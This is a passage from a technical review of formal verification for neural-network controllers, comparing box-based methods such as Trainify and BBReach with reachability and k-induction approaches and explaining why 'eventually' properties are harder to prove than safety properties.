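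For the mountain car, though, this second step would make AF(p > 0.45) impossible to prove. The formula doesn't include velocity, so the merged model would keep only position. The car starts at rest, and under the paper's equations its position doesn't change in the first step. The merged model would therefore have an arrow from the starting interval back to itself, and a path could follow this arrow forever without reaching the hilltop.

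### Splitting the boxes that fail

Trainify's response to a failed check comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique in model checking. CEGAR usually checks a fixed system. When the abstract model produces a counterexample, the program tests whether the real system can behave that way. If it can, the program reports a bug; otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the program splits abstract states to remove it.

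Trainify skips the test and always splits the failing boxes. Testing would require finding an initial state from which the car really enters the failing box, and Jin and colleagues explain that the abstraction hides this information. They accept that skipping the test causes some unnecessary rounds of training.

Splitting a box can help whether the counterexample was spurious or real. If it was spurious, smaller boxes give a more precise model. If it was real, the network can now choose a different action in each half.

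Suppose AF(p > 0.45) fails at the box with p between 0 and 0.2 and v between 0 and 0.02. Trainify replaces that box with two, one with p from 0 to 0.1 and the other with p from 0.1 to 0.2. Both keep the full velocity range because Trainify splits only along variables that occur in the formula. Halving the box along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ boxes. The Tora benchmark has four variables, so this would create 16 boxes, but its formula mentions only two variables, so Trainify creates four.

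For the mountain car, this saving has a drawback. If AF(p > 0.45) is the only formula, splitting never narrows the velocity ranges, so the initial grid must already be fine enough in velocity for a proof to exist.

After the split, training resumes on the new boxes, and the cycle repeats until every formula passes. The paper doesn't prove that the cycle ever ends.

### Nine properties on six tasks

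Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control problems. Besides the mountain car, these were:

- a pendulum that should swing up and stay upright
- a cart that balances a pole
- B1 and B2, two small nonlinear systems that must each reach a target region
- Tora, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside it.

They trained ten networks, one or two per task, and defined one or two properties for each task. This gave 16 combinations of network and property. For comparison, they trained each network with the corresponding standard algorithm, without boxes.

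Their own check doesn't work on the conventional controllers, which may take many different actions within a box. They checked these with Verisig 2.0, an existing tool that over-approximates the set of states the system can be in after each step. The last column of the table gives the results.

| Task | Property | Conventional controllers verified |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | AF(p > 0.45) | 2 of 2 |
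| Mountain car | AG(if p is within 0.05 of 0.2, then v > 0.02) | not applicable (2) |
| Pendulum | AG(angle between −π/2 and π/2) | not applicable (1) |
| Cart-pole | AG for n steps(cart position within ±2.4, pole angle within ±0.21) | not applicable (1) |
| B1 | AF(x₁ in [0, 0.2] and x₂ in [0.05, 0.3]) | 2 of 2 |
| B1 | AG(x₁ and x₂ within ±1.5) | 2 of 2 |
| B2 | AF(x₁ in [−0.3, 0.1] and x₂ in [−0.35, 0.5]) | 0 of 2 |
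| B2 | A(safe U target) or AG(safe), with x₁ and x₂ within ±1.5 as "safe" | not applicable (2) |
| Tora | AG for n steps(x₁ and x₃ within ±1.5) | 2 of 2 |

Trainify verified all 16 of its cases, and simulations of those controllers found no violations. Verisig verified 8 of the 16 conventional cases and could not be applied to six of the others, so the result doesn't mean that half the conventional controllers were faulty. Jin and colleagues say the properties were the reason Verisig could not be applied, but the pendulum property has the same form as the safety property that Verisig verified on B1. In the pendulum and cart-pole cases, a likelier reason is that the networks used ReLU neurons, which Verisig 2.0 doesn't support, according to *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022).

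In the remaining two cases, which concern AF(target) on B2, the conventional controllers did violate the property. Verisig returned "unknown" because the region it computed only partly overlapped the target, but in simulation the two controllers missed the target 27 and 23 times. They still earned more reward than Trainify's controllers, averaging −26 against −29 for the smaller network and −24 against −27 for the larger one. The conventional cart-pole controller also violated its property in 12 simulations, although it earned the same 500 points as Trainify's.

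In the other tasks, the boxes did not measurably reduce reward. Over 100 runs per controller, Trainify's mountain car controllers averaged −112 and −110, against −116 and −111 for conventional training. Across all ten networks, Trainify scored higher on four and lower only on the two B2 networks. The paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

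The main advantage in speed appears with large networks. The table compares the time per check for AF properties, in seconds.

| Network | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2 layers of 16 neurons | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car, 2 layers of 200 neurons | 29.1 | 3,709 |
| B1, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 89.0 | 4.6 |
| B1, 2 layers of 100 neurons | 66 | 28.2 |

Verisig has to approximate the network, so its time grows steeply with network size, while Trainify's barely changes for the mountain car. On B1, where the networks are small, Verisig was faster. Trainify's slowest check, for the cart-pole, took 3,266 seconds. Trainify's times are averages for a single check, which it has to repeat in every round.

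Jin and colleagues also tested the controllers with random noise added to the state. As long as the noise was fairly small, reward fell more slowly for Trainify's controllers than for conventional ones, probably because a slightly wrong reading often falls in the same box as the true state and so produces the same action. The formal check, however, assumes that the controller always receives the correct box.

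### What the results leave open

The paper doesn't report how many boxes the final partitions contained, how fine the first grid was, or how many rounds each task took. It also omits the number of simulations, so we can't calculate failure rates from the 27 and 23 misses on B2. It gives no value of n for the properties limited to n steps.

The paper also does not state which starting positions the mountain car proof covers. AF(p > 0.45) is a claim about the initial set, and a proof for a narrow interval is much easier than one for the simulator's whole range from −0.6 to −0.4. The pendulum task description allows a random starting position, but the initial set must be restricted there, because a pendulum that starts hanging down already violates the property that its angle stays within π/2 of upright.

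It is also unclear whether one controller satisfied both properties of a task. For the larger mountain car network, Trainify's average training time per round was 453 seconds for AF(p > 0.45) and 462 seconds for the speed property, while the conventional controller's time was the same for both. This suggests that Trainify trained a separate controller for each property, which would be an easier test than requiring one controller to satisfy both.

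### Before Trainify: a fixed grid

The 2021 paper *Learning on Abstract Domains* gives a better idea of how many boxes are involved. Its networks already took box bounds as input, but the grid was fixed and there was no refinement loop. The requirements were LTL formulas, which Spot, an existing model checker, checked after training.

For the mountain car, the boxes were 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in velocity. A full grid of these boxes would have about 25 billion, but the checker only has to explore those the car might reach. For a car starting at rest between p = −0.5001 and p = −0.5, it explored 1.3 million boxes and proved in 1,154 seconds that the car eventually reaches p ≥ 0.5. This starting interval is 1/2,000 as wide as the simulator's starting range.

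At the same rate of about 1,100 boxes per second, Trainify's 27 to 29 seconds would be enough for roughly 30,000 boxes. This estimate is rough because the two systems use different model checkers and Trainify's time is an average over rounds.

The earlier method could also allow for disturbances by widening each successor range before drawing the arrows. With position errors of up to 0.0001 per step, the mountain car proof still succeeded, but it needed 3.9 million boxes and took about an hour.

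On larger systems, the search stopped at its limit of 10 million boxes, after about four hours for the cart-pole and six hours for a platoon of four cars with seven state variables. *Learning on Abstract Domains* lists both properties as verified on the part explored, but both are AG properties, and a partial search can't rule out unsafe states in the rest.

Model checking failed on one pendulum property, which requires that whenever the angle is zero or negative, the angular velocity must eventually be zero or positive. The counterexample came from over-approximation, so it didn't show that the controller was wrong. With a fixed grid, the only remedy is to choose a finer one and start again. The paper ends by proposing that counterexamples should guide the learning, which Trainify later did.

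Its experiments also show that the best box size depends on the task. With three different grids, the pendulum controllers performed almost equally well, while the mountain car and cart-pole controllers improved as the boxes became smaller. A single grid chosen in advance may therefore be finer than necessary for one system and too coarse for another.

### After Trainify: following the reachable set

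BBReach, the tool that Tian and colleagues built next, still assigns one action to each box but doesn't construct a Kripke structure. A fixed layer at the front of the network rounds each state variable down and up to the nearest grid lines. The later layers receive only these bounds, so standard training algorithms work unchanged.

To check a controller, BBReach follows the set of possible states through time:

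1. Cut the current set along the grid lines, so that each piece has a single action.
2. Query the network for each piece and compute a box that contains all its successors.
3. Merge boxes that lie close together, and repeat for the next step.

Without merging, the number of boxes grows rapidly. Merging keeps it small but includes some states that the system can't reach. For step 2, BBReach uses Ariadne, a tool that encloses the solutions of differential equations with explicit error bounds. Ariadne is a firmer basis for a proof than a general numerical optimiser.

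The property is reach-avoid within a fixed time, which is stronger than AF(target).

Tian and colleagues tested seven tasks with two to six state variables, though not the mountain car. They trained four networks per task, and BBReach verified all 28. They also trained conventional networks of the same sizes for two other tools. Polar verified 24 of these, and Verisig 2.0 verified 11 of the 14 it supports. The largest task was a six-variable cruise control system. For a tanh network with four layers of 100 neurons on that task, BBReach took 15 seconds on a single core, while Polar took 677 seconds and Verisig took 2,617. Polar was faster on some small networks.

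This comparison covers training and verification together, because each tool worked on controllers trained in its own way. It doesn't show that BBReach is better at verifying a given network, and BBReach can't verify an ordinary network at all.

The same researchers later gave each box a linear rule instead of a constant action. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) followed the reachable set of piecewise-constant controllers for more than 850 steps in a docking task, but they describe their test systems as relatively low-dimensional. The obstacle to handling larger systems is the number of boxes, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 intervals per variable, the car's two-variable grid has 10,000 boxes, and a six-variable grid has a trillion. Exploring only the reachable boxes helps, but in the worst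 case their number also grows exponentially.

Zhang lists two open problems, high-dimensional systems and randomness, and suggests that high-dimensional systems will need more sophisticated shapes than boxes. Jin and colleagues had proposed an extension to controllers that choose their actions at random, which attaches the probability of each action to the arrows and passes the result to a probabilistic model checker. In 2025, Junfeng Yang and co-authors published a method for verifying such controllers after training on boxes.

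## Why is "eventually" harder to prove than "never"?

A model built from boxes contains every real run, along with runs that no car can follow. These extra runs block a proof that the car never enters an unsafe state only if one of them enters an unsafe box. They cause much more trouble for a proof that the car eventually arrives, because a single extra run that circles forever without arriving makes the formula fail.

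### Loops that miss the target

In a finite model, AF(target) holds exactly when no run can enter a cycle of non-target states before reaching the target. If a run can enter such a cycle, it can stay there forever, so AF(target) is false. Conversely, if AF(target) is false, some infinite run never reaches the target. Because the model has finitely many states, that run must visit some state twice, and the part between the two visits is a cycle of non-target states.

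A counterexample to AF is therefore shaped like a lasso, with a stem that leads from an initial state to a loop. *A Short Counterexample Property for Safety and Liveness Verification* (2016) credits this observation to Vardi and Wolper. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), a format for exchanging software verification tasks, uses lassos to record liveness violations. A counterexample to AG(safe) is just a stem that ends in an unsafe state.

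AG therefore tolerates far more imprecision than AF. Suppose every box the model can reach is safe, and over-approximation adds a thousand false arrows between these boxes. AG(safe) still holds because the arrows lead only to boxes that were already reachable, but AF(target) fails if even one arrow closes a loop on the way to the target.

A false loop can arise even when every arrow is genuine. If one car can go from box A to box B, and a different car can go from B to A, the model contains a loop through A and B, but perhaps no single car could ever go round it twice.

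A successful check of AF also proves that the target is reached within N steps, which is a safety property. In any finite structure, N can be set to the number of states, but counting boxes this way gives a very loose deadline. The group explored 1.3 million boxes in its 2021 mountain car proof, whereas the car needs roughly a hundred steps. The longest path through the boxes gives a tighter deadline and is easy to compute when there are no loops.

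It follows that we can't use a finite model to prove AF for a system that always reaches its target but has no upper limit on how many steps it takes. Suppose a number x starts above 0 and at most 0.5, doubles at every step, and has to reach 1. It always does, but it takes 10 steps from 0.001, 20 steps from 0.000001, and more still from numbers closer to 0. However finely we divide the starting range into intervals, the interval next to 0 contains some number and its double, so it has an arrow back to itself.

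To get around this, *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (2021) lets the abstraction depend on the run, for systems whose states are logical structures. At some point in a run, the method freezes the finite set of elements that the run has touched so far, then compares later states only on those elements. It then proves that no run forms an "abstract lasso". The absence of abstract lassos is a safety property that implies the original liveness property.

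### A box that leads back to itself

The mountain car shows how easily a false loop arises. The arithmetic below uses the equations in the Trainify paper but does not appear there.

In the box with p between 0 and 0.2 and v between 0 and 0.02, the controller accelerates right. One of the box's four arrows leads back to the box itself, and the velocity range that Jin and colleagues print would produce the same arrow. If the car can reach this box, AF(p > 0.45) fails in the model.

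No real car can stay in the box. For p between 0 and 0.2, cos(3p) is between 0.825 and 1, so the slope takes away more velocity than the engine adds. The velocity falls by at least 0.00106 per step. It starts at 0.02 or less, so it is negative after at most 19 steps, and by then the car has left the box.

Splitting the box along position, as Trainify does for this formula, never removes the loop. Each piece covers positions p from a to b and the full velocity range. One step later, the position range is a to b + 0.02, and the velocity range runs from below zero to above 0.016, whichever way the engine pushes. Both ranges overlap the piece, so it has an arrow back to itself, however narrow it is.

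After eight halvings, the pieces are less than 0.0008 wide. A car that still has a non-negative velocity after the step must have started with a velocity of at least 0.00106, so it has moved further than the width of the piece. No real car can therefore be in the same piece at two successive steps. The arrow remains only because the method computes the position and velocity ranges separately, and so loses the fact that the cars that still have a non-negative velocity are the ones that have left the piece. An octagon, which Jin and colleagues mention as a shape that is tighter than a box but takes more computation, could record this connection and would remove the arrow.

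With boxes, splitting the velocity range solves the problem. Halving it five times gives 32 bands, each 0.000625 wide. The velocity falls by more than this width at every step, so every arrow that stays between p = 0 and p = 0.2 leads to a lower band. No loop remains in this region, and every path leaves it within 32 steps. No number of position splits can prove this, but these 32 boxes do, even though each is still 0.2 wide in position.

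Other parts of the track need narrower bands. At about p = −0.39, a push to the right exactly balances the slope. If the controller pushed right there, a car at rest would stay forever, so that loop is real and only a different action can remove it.

Dropping velocity from the model, as Trainify's merging step would for this formula, is sound but makes things worse. If the car is in the same position interval at two different times before it arrives, the merged model has a loop through that interval. A car that has to back up to gather speed returns to positions it has already passed, and only its velocity distinguishes the two visits. AF therefore fails in the merged model for any such car, however good its controller.

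This does not show that Trainify's published mountain car result is wrong. The initial grid may already have been fine enough in velocity, and Jin and colleagues may not have used the merging step for a system with only two variables.

False loops have caused a grid-based method to fail in practice. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) studied a spacecraft that must dock with another in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the target is a square 0.7 metres wide around the other craft. They divided the state space into cells, used the neural network verifier Marabou to find which cells lead to which, and looked for cycles.

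They ignored the arrow from a cell back to itself if a velocity component keeps the same sign throughout the cell, because the craft then keeps drifting in one direction and must eventually leave. For cells where the velocity could change sign, they made the velocity range so narrow that the craft would leave it in a single step. Ignoring arrows weakens the deadline, since the craft may spend many steps in one cell. In their example, the cells are about 1.56 metres wide and the slowest drift is about 0.0002 metres per second, so a crossing could take 8,000 seconds.

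As Mandal and colleagues refined the grid, they kept finding longer cycles, and every cell had a path that led out of the grid. In one false path, the craft heads towards the target for three cells, enters a cell where one velocity component has the opposite sign, and then drifts away. They concluded that such paths were too hard to rule out and abandoned the grid. Trainify did prove AF properties with boxes, but its systems had two state variables and it could retrain the controller when a proof failed.

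### Following the whole set through time

Loops appear because a box model doesn't record when the car was in each box. Reachability tools such as Verisig 2.0 and BBReach track this by computing a separate set of possible states for each step. Even if the set at step 50 overlaps the set at step 5, the overlap doesn't create a loop.

A proof of AF requires the whole set to lie inside the target at some step. If the set only overlaps the target, the part outside may contain a real run that has missed the target, or it may be there only because of over-approximation. The tool can't distinguish the two cases, so it returns "unknown", as Verisig 2.0 did on B2.

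In one respect, "eventually" is the easier property for these tools, because a proof of AF can stop once the set is inside the target, whereas a proof of AG has to cover all future steps. Following the set for 100 steps proves safety for only those 100 steps, unless the set falls back inside a region that the tool has already covered. AF is difficult because over-approximation errors accumulate from step to step, and the set can grow too large to fit inside the target. Mandal and colleagues also tried this method on the docking problem but couldn't construct a sequence of sets that ended inside the target.

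It has worked for the mountain car. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, verified a conventional network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons on the continuous version of the task. Their tool relies on the fact that the sigmoid function σ, which each neuron applies to its input, solves a simple differential equation. For an input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then g starts at 0.5 when t = 0, follows

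dg/dt = x·g·(1 − g),

and equals σ(x) when t = 1. Verisig replaces each layer of the network by equations of this kind, running for one unit of artificial time. Flow*, an existing tool for differential equations, can then follow the network and the car together.

The property was that the car reaches the hilltop with a total reward of at least 90. The car receives 100 on arrival and loses 0.1 times the square of its action at each step. The action lies between −1 and 1, so a car that arrives within 100 steps always has a total reward of at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues split the starting range into 13 pieces because the network acts very differently from different starting positions and a single large set would have grown too fast.

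| Starting positions | Pieces | Proven maximum number of steps | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.57 to −0.40 | 10 | 100 | 465 to 1,424 s |
| −0.58 to −0.57 | 1 | 109 | 793 s |
| −0.59 to −0.58 | 1 | 112 | 1,307 s |
| −0.60 to −0.59 | 1 | not verified | – |

The 12 successful proofs cover 95% of the simulator's starting range and took about three hours in total. The widest piece spans 0.03, which is 300 times the width of the interval in the 2021 grid proof, although the two versions of the task differ in engine strength. The computed sets stayed small while the car backed up the left hill, then grew as it sped down again, but remained small enough for the proof to succeed.

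In the last piece, which covers starting positions between −0.6 and −0.59, Ivanov and colleagues found a real counterexample to the reward requirement. A car that starts at −0.6 ends with a reward of 88. This run still satisfies AF, because the only positive reward is the 100 for reaching the top, so the car must have arrived. It remains unproved whether the car reaches the top from every other position in that interval.

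### Checking k steps at a time

A third approach is to write several consecutive steps of the system as one formula and use a solver to check whether a bad sequence of states exists. Bounded model checking does this for sequences that begin in an initial state. It works well for finding violations of AG, because a path to an unsafe state is finite. To refute AF, the solver has to find a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the target. A car with real-valued position and velocity might rock in the valley forever without returning to exactly the same state, and then there is no lasso to find.

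To prove a property, the usual tool is k-induction, which allows the sequence to begin anywhere. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it for liveness by asking whether there are k states x₁, …, x_k such that

- each state can follow the one before it, and
- none of them is in the target.

If the solver proves that no such sequence exists, every run reaches the target in fewer than k steps, so this method also gives a deadline. If one exists, the result is inconclusive, because the sequence may begin in a state that no real run visits, or the system may need more steps. The next attempt then uses a larger k.

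Amir and colleagues applied this to Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. They reported proving that under persistently excellent network conditions, Aurora eventually raises its sending rate. The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The corresponding property for poor conditions, that Aurora eventually lowers the rate, needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours. However, *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) reports that Amir and colleagues encoded a property of Aurora incorrectly in their papers on this tool, and says that they confirmed the error. These results are therefore better evidence of how the method works than of how Aurora behaves.

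The main limitation is that solving time can grow exponentially with k, the number of steps, because the formula contains a copy of the network for every step. The mountain car needs around 100 steps to reach the top, so k would have to be at least that large.

Mandal and colleagues avoided such long sequences in the docking problem by proving that the craft makes progress, rather than that it arrives. They measured distance as |x| + |y| and speed as the sum of the absolute values of the two velocities. Distance alone wasn't enough, because the craft sometimes has to move away before it can turn round. They proved that from every state, after some number k of steps, either the distance or the speed has fallen by more than a fixed amount ε. The craft must therefore move closer at some point, because otherwise its speed would have to keep falling by more than ε, and speed can't go below zero.

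The controller from an earlier benchmark failed this test. In many regions, the solver found counterexamples for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. In one counterexample, the craft started almost at rest less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away, and turned round only after many steps. The researchers therefore retrained the controller to make it easier to verify. They cut the hidden layers from 256 neurons to 20, changed the reward to use the same distance measure as the proof, and removed two speed-related inputs that had encouraged erratic paths.

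The new controller passed verification for positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis and velocities up to 0.2 metres per second in each direction. The proof required splitting this space into 71 regions, with k between 1 and 12. Half the regions took less than two seconds to verify, while the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest.

Mandal and colleagues point out that this still does not prove the craft arrives. They say a proof also requires that, once the craft starts to move closer, it gets closer by at least ε within some number of steps. They left this second property unproved.

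Even together, the two properties as the paper states them would not guarantee arrival. Suppose the craft alternates forever between state A, at distance 9 with speed 1, and state B, at distance 10 with speed 0.5. Its speed falls when it goes from A to B and its distance falls when it goes back, so the first property holds at every step. The second also holds, because whenever the craft gets closer, it gets closer by a full unit. The craft therefore satisfies both properties without ever arriving, though the spacecraft's equations may well rule out this particular loop.

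The loop is possible because distance and speed can each rise while the other falls. A quantity that had to fall by a fixed amount at every step, and could not go below some limit, would rule out every loop. Velocity is such a quantity in the car's box, but not over the whole climb, because the car has to speed up as well as slow down. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir et al., 2024) instead trains a second neural network to compute a suitable quantity from the state.

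## How does a failed check change the controller?

When a formula fails, Trainify splits the failing boxes and trains again, but the reward still doesn't reflect that the car missed the hilltop, or by how much. Verifiers usually compute more than a pass or a fail. A reachability tool computes the set of states the car can be in at each step, so it can measure how far that set stays from the target. A solver can search for a weaker requirement that the network does meet. If a car hits an obstacle, the reachable sets also help find the earlier step at which a different action would have avoided the collision.

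Researchers have used information from a failed check to adjust a network's weights, its reward or its individual actions. Methods also differ in which failures they respond to, which matters for AF(target). Some change the controller when it misses the target, and others only when it enters an unsafe state.

### Training on the distance to the target

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, drop the reward and train on the verifier's output alone. Their requirement is reach-avoid within a fixed time. For the current controller, they compute the set of all states the system can reach in that time, and from it two numbers:

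- d_unsafe is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set. If the two overlap, it is minus the size of the overlap.
- d_target is the size of the overlap between the reachable set and the target. If they don't overlap, it is minus the squared distance between them.

Training maximises d_unsafe + λ·d_target, where λ is a weight, and can stop once both numbers are positive.

To do this, the program needs to know how the controller's parameters affect the two numbers, but a reachability tool has no simple formula to differentiate. Wang and colleagues therefore try two nearby controllers. If θ stands for the parameters and p for a small change to them,

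slope ≈ (d(θ + p) − d(θ − p)) / 2p.

One of their tasks is cruise control. A car follows a vehicle that drives at a constant speed of 40. The distance s between them and the car's own speed v obey

ds/dt = 40 − v

dv/dt = −0.2v + u

where u is the controller's output. The car starts at a distance of 122 to 124 and a speed of 48 to 52. The distance must not fall to 120, and the car must reach a distance between 145 and 155 at a speed between 39.5 and 40.5. The controller is u = θ₁s + θ₂v, so it has only two parameters.

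Suppose that, at the right speed, the point in the current controller's reachable set nearest the target is at a distance of 135, which is 10 short of the target. Then d_target is −10² = −100. Raising θ₁ slightly moves the nearest point to 137 and changes d_target to −64, while lowering it slightly moves the point to 133 and changes d_target to −144. The slope is positive, so the program raises θ₁ and computes the reachable sets again for the new controller.

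Wang and colleagues also tried the Wasserstein distance. If two sets are pictured as piles of sand of equal weight, it is the average distance the grains would have to move to turn one pile into the other. This version of the method uses only the set at the last step, which training moves closer to the target and farther from the unsafe set.

The two learned cruise controllers show this difference. The geometric distance produced u = 0.659s − 2.377v. Under the equations above, the car passes through a corner of the target, which satisfies "eventually", but then settles just outside it, at a distance of 156.4. The Wasserstein distance produced u = 0.868s − 3.035v. With this controller, the car also satisfies "eventually" and settles well inside the target, at 149.1. Under the same equations, both cars need at least about 100 steps of 0.1 seconds to reach the target. Wang and colleagues give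 a horizon of 50 steps, so one of the printed values is probably wrong.

The second task was to control the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables, using a network with only two hidden neurons. The table compares both versions with DDPG, the standard algorithm, using 500 simulated runs.

| Task | Training signal | Updates | Runs that reached the target | Verifier's result |
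|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Reward (DDPG) | 13,600 | 99.8% | unknown |
| Cruise control | Geometric distance | 62 | 100% | reach-avoid |
| Cruise control | Wasserstein distance | 64 | 100% | reach-avoid |
| Oscillator | Reward (DDPG) | 13,700 | 79.2% | unknown |
| Oscillator | Geometric distance | 65 | 100% | reach-avoid |
| Oscillator | Wasserstein distance | 55 | 100% | reach-avoid |

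The number of updates is not a fair measure of computing time, because each update based on a distance requires computing at least two reachable sets. With the Wasserstein distance on the oscillator, each update took about 86 seconds, so 55 updates to a tiny network took well over an hour.

The training signal is also weaker than a proof, because a positive d_target shows only that the reachable set overlaps the target. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and after training they cut the initial set into pieces and keep the pieces that pass on their own. However, their stated test for each piece is again overlap with the target, so passing it is not a proof either. For the oscillator, the pieces that passed with the geometric distance cover 60% of the initial set.

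Training can also stall. In the cruise control task, the car has to brake hard and then speed up again, so the controller's output must change sharply with the state. For a neural network, this makes the computed set so loose that small changes to the parameters may not move it, leaving no gradient to follow. Wang and colleagues failed to train a network for this task over 75 steps for this reason. They avoided the problem by using a network for the first 6 steps, to prevent a collision, and a linear controller for the next 50.

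### Differentiating through the verifier

Trying nearby controllers works for a handful of parameters, but each pair of set computations gives the slope in only one direction, and an ordinary network has thousands of weights. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) makes the set computation differentiable. Automatic differentiation, which supplies the gradients in neural network training, then gives the slope for every weight at once.

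Their tool, DiffReach, describes a set of states by a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. In its simplest form this is

c + A·z + I,

where z contains the state variables and the time, c and A are arrays of numbers, and I is the error interval. Taylor models normally grow as they gain more terms. DiffReach keeps them to a fixed size, roughly n² numbers for n state variables, so a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel. To pass a set through a neural network, it uses CROWN, an existing method that encloses the network's output between linear functions.

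In each training iteration, the program computes the reachable set, adds a penalty for its size to the ordinary loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total. It lengthens the horizon and increases the uncertainty in stages. Small reachable sets make later proofs easier, but they don't bring the system closer to its target. For example, a controller that lets every mountain car come to rest on the valley floor has a small reachable set, even though no car reaches the target at the top of the hill.

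Shen and Chou use the same sets to plan a robot's actions. The planner minimises a task cost along one predicted run while requiring the sets to meet a condition, such as avoiding collisions. Reaching the target is part of the cost, so the sets don't guarantee it. They tested the approach on a quadrotor and a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including on real hardware, in up to 72 dimensions. The box-based methods in the earlier sections mostly handled two to six.

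Verified Safe RL, a 2024 method, similarly trains a controller to be provably safe for a fixed number of steps and relies on the reward to train it to reach the destination.

### Penalties that depend on how badly the check failed

Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, keep the reward and add penalties to it. Their training program, Reintrainer, relies on Reinfier, a tool that translates requirements for existing verifiers such as Marabou and Verisig. Reinfier is also the tool that exposed the wrongly encoded property of Aurora.

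When a requirement fails, Reinfier searches for the strictest version that the network satisfies. For example, suppose the network's output must be above 0 whenever its input is positive. If the check fails, Reinfier tries lower limits between −10 and 0, halving the search interval each time. If it can prove that the output stays above −5 but can't prove any higher limit, the gap between the required and proven limits is 5. After more training, the best provable limit might be −2. The requirement still fails, but the gap has shrunk to 2, which shows progress that a pass/fail result would not.

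Reintrainer also measures how serious each violation is. For the mountain car, it requires that a car already moving right at speed near the valley floor must not accelerate left. This rule applies when the car's position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and its velocity is between 0.03 and 0.07. The penalty for breaking it grows with the distance from the edge of this region, because a car near the edge is close to a state where the rule no longer applies.

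Take two violations at a velocity of 0.05. Each variable gets a score between 0 and 1, and 0.05 scores 0.5 because it is halfway from 0.03 to 0.07, the simulator's maximum. A position of −0.5 is in the middle of its range and scores 1, while −0.41 is close to the edge and scores 0.1. If both variables have equal weight, the combined scores are

- at p = −0.5: √(1² + 0.5²) / 2 ≈ 0.56
- at p = −0.41: √(0.1² + 0.5²) / 2 ≈ 0.25.

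The penalty for the first violation is therefore about twice as large. In practice, Reintrainer gives more weight to variables that the network's output is more sensitive to.

Finally, Reintrainer multiplies the penalty by a factor that increases with the gap. In one experiment, the factor was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.99 for a gap of 5 and 0.5 for a gap of 0. How much the factor varies depends heavily on the gap's units. For tasks with discrete actions, Reintrainer by default measures the gap in the first state variable, which for the mountain car is position. That gap can't exceed 0.2, the width of the region, so with this formula the factor would only range from 0.5 to 0.55.

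If the requirement is to reach a target, blame can't fall on the last step alone. Reintrainer works backwards through the recorded run and gives step t the extra reward

E_t = λ·F_{t+1} − F_t + μ·E_{t+1},

where F_t is the score of step t, negative for violations, and λ and μ are discount factors. A step gains if the next one scores better, and it also receives a share of what later steps gain.

Yang and colleagues argue that these extra rewards don't change which controller is optimal. They use a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about extra rewards of the form γ·ψ(next state) − ψ(state), where ψ depends only on the state. But the sign of Reintrainer's score depends on whether the action obeys the rule, so the score doesn't meet that condition. The argument also ignores the μ term, treating it as small. Even if the theorem did apply, the penalties could not help when they matter most, which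 is when the controller with the highest reward breaks the rule. The guarantee comes from the final check, which the controller has to pass regardless of the penalties.

An experiment on the pendulum compared penalties, with 20 training runs for each. A fixed penalty for every violation gave an average reward of −153.7, the full method gave −144.8, and ordinary training without penalties gave −146.5. The full method is clearly better than the fixed penalty, but its lead over ordinary training is well within the variation between runs. The experiment doesn't show which penalty is best at making a failing controller pass, because it measured only reward and ordinary training already satisfied the pendulum requirement in the main comparison.

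### A retest of Trainify

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues trained controllers on the six tasks from the Trainify paper, using Reintrainer, Trainify and the corresponding standard algorithm. They then checked the final networks.

| Task | Requirement in the retest | Reintrainer | Trainify | Standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | Don't accelerate left when moving right at speed near the valley floor | pass | fail | fail |
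| Cart-pole | Push right when near the left edge, moving right, with the pole tilting right | pass | fail | fail |
| Pendulum | No large torque near the upright position | pass | pass | pass |
| B1 | Eventually reach the target | pass | pass | pass |
| B2 | Eventually reach the target | pass | pass | pass |
| Tora, two networks | Always stay in the safe region | pass | fail | fail |

The mountain car result is consistent with the earlier proof of AF(p > 0.45) because the retest used a rule about a single action. A verifier can check this rule without the car's equations of motion. A car can break it in some states and still reach the hilltop, and a car that stays parked on the valley floor satisfies it. The cart-pole rule also concerns a single action, whereas Jin and colleagues had proved that the cart and pole stay within bounds for a number of steps.

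Only B1 and B2 test whether the system reaches a target, and every method passed both, including the standard algorithm on B2. Jin and colleagues had found that both of their conventional B2 controllers sometimes missed the target in simulation. Both findings can be true because the networks were trained separately. Since ordinary training was enough in the retest, its results don't show that Reintrainer's penalties help a controller reach the target.

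Reinfier could make such a pass too easy, because its general formula for liveness can include the assumption that no state repeats. This would exclude the lassos that refute AF. The requirements listed for B1 and B2 don't include this assumption, so it may not have affected them.

The two papers do seem to disagree on Tora. Jin and colleagues verified that both Trainify's controllers and the conventional ones keep the system in the safe region, but both kinds failed in the retest. The earlier property covered only n steps, while the later one covers every step, so controllers that leave the region after step n would explain both results. The systems may also differ. The Tora equations printed in the retest set the cart's next position equal to its current velocity, which makes sense only as a rate of change, and Yang and colleagues don't state the time step.

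### Finding the decision that came too late

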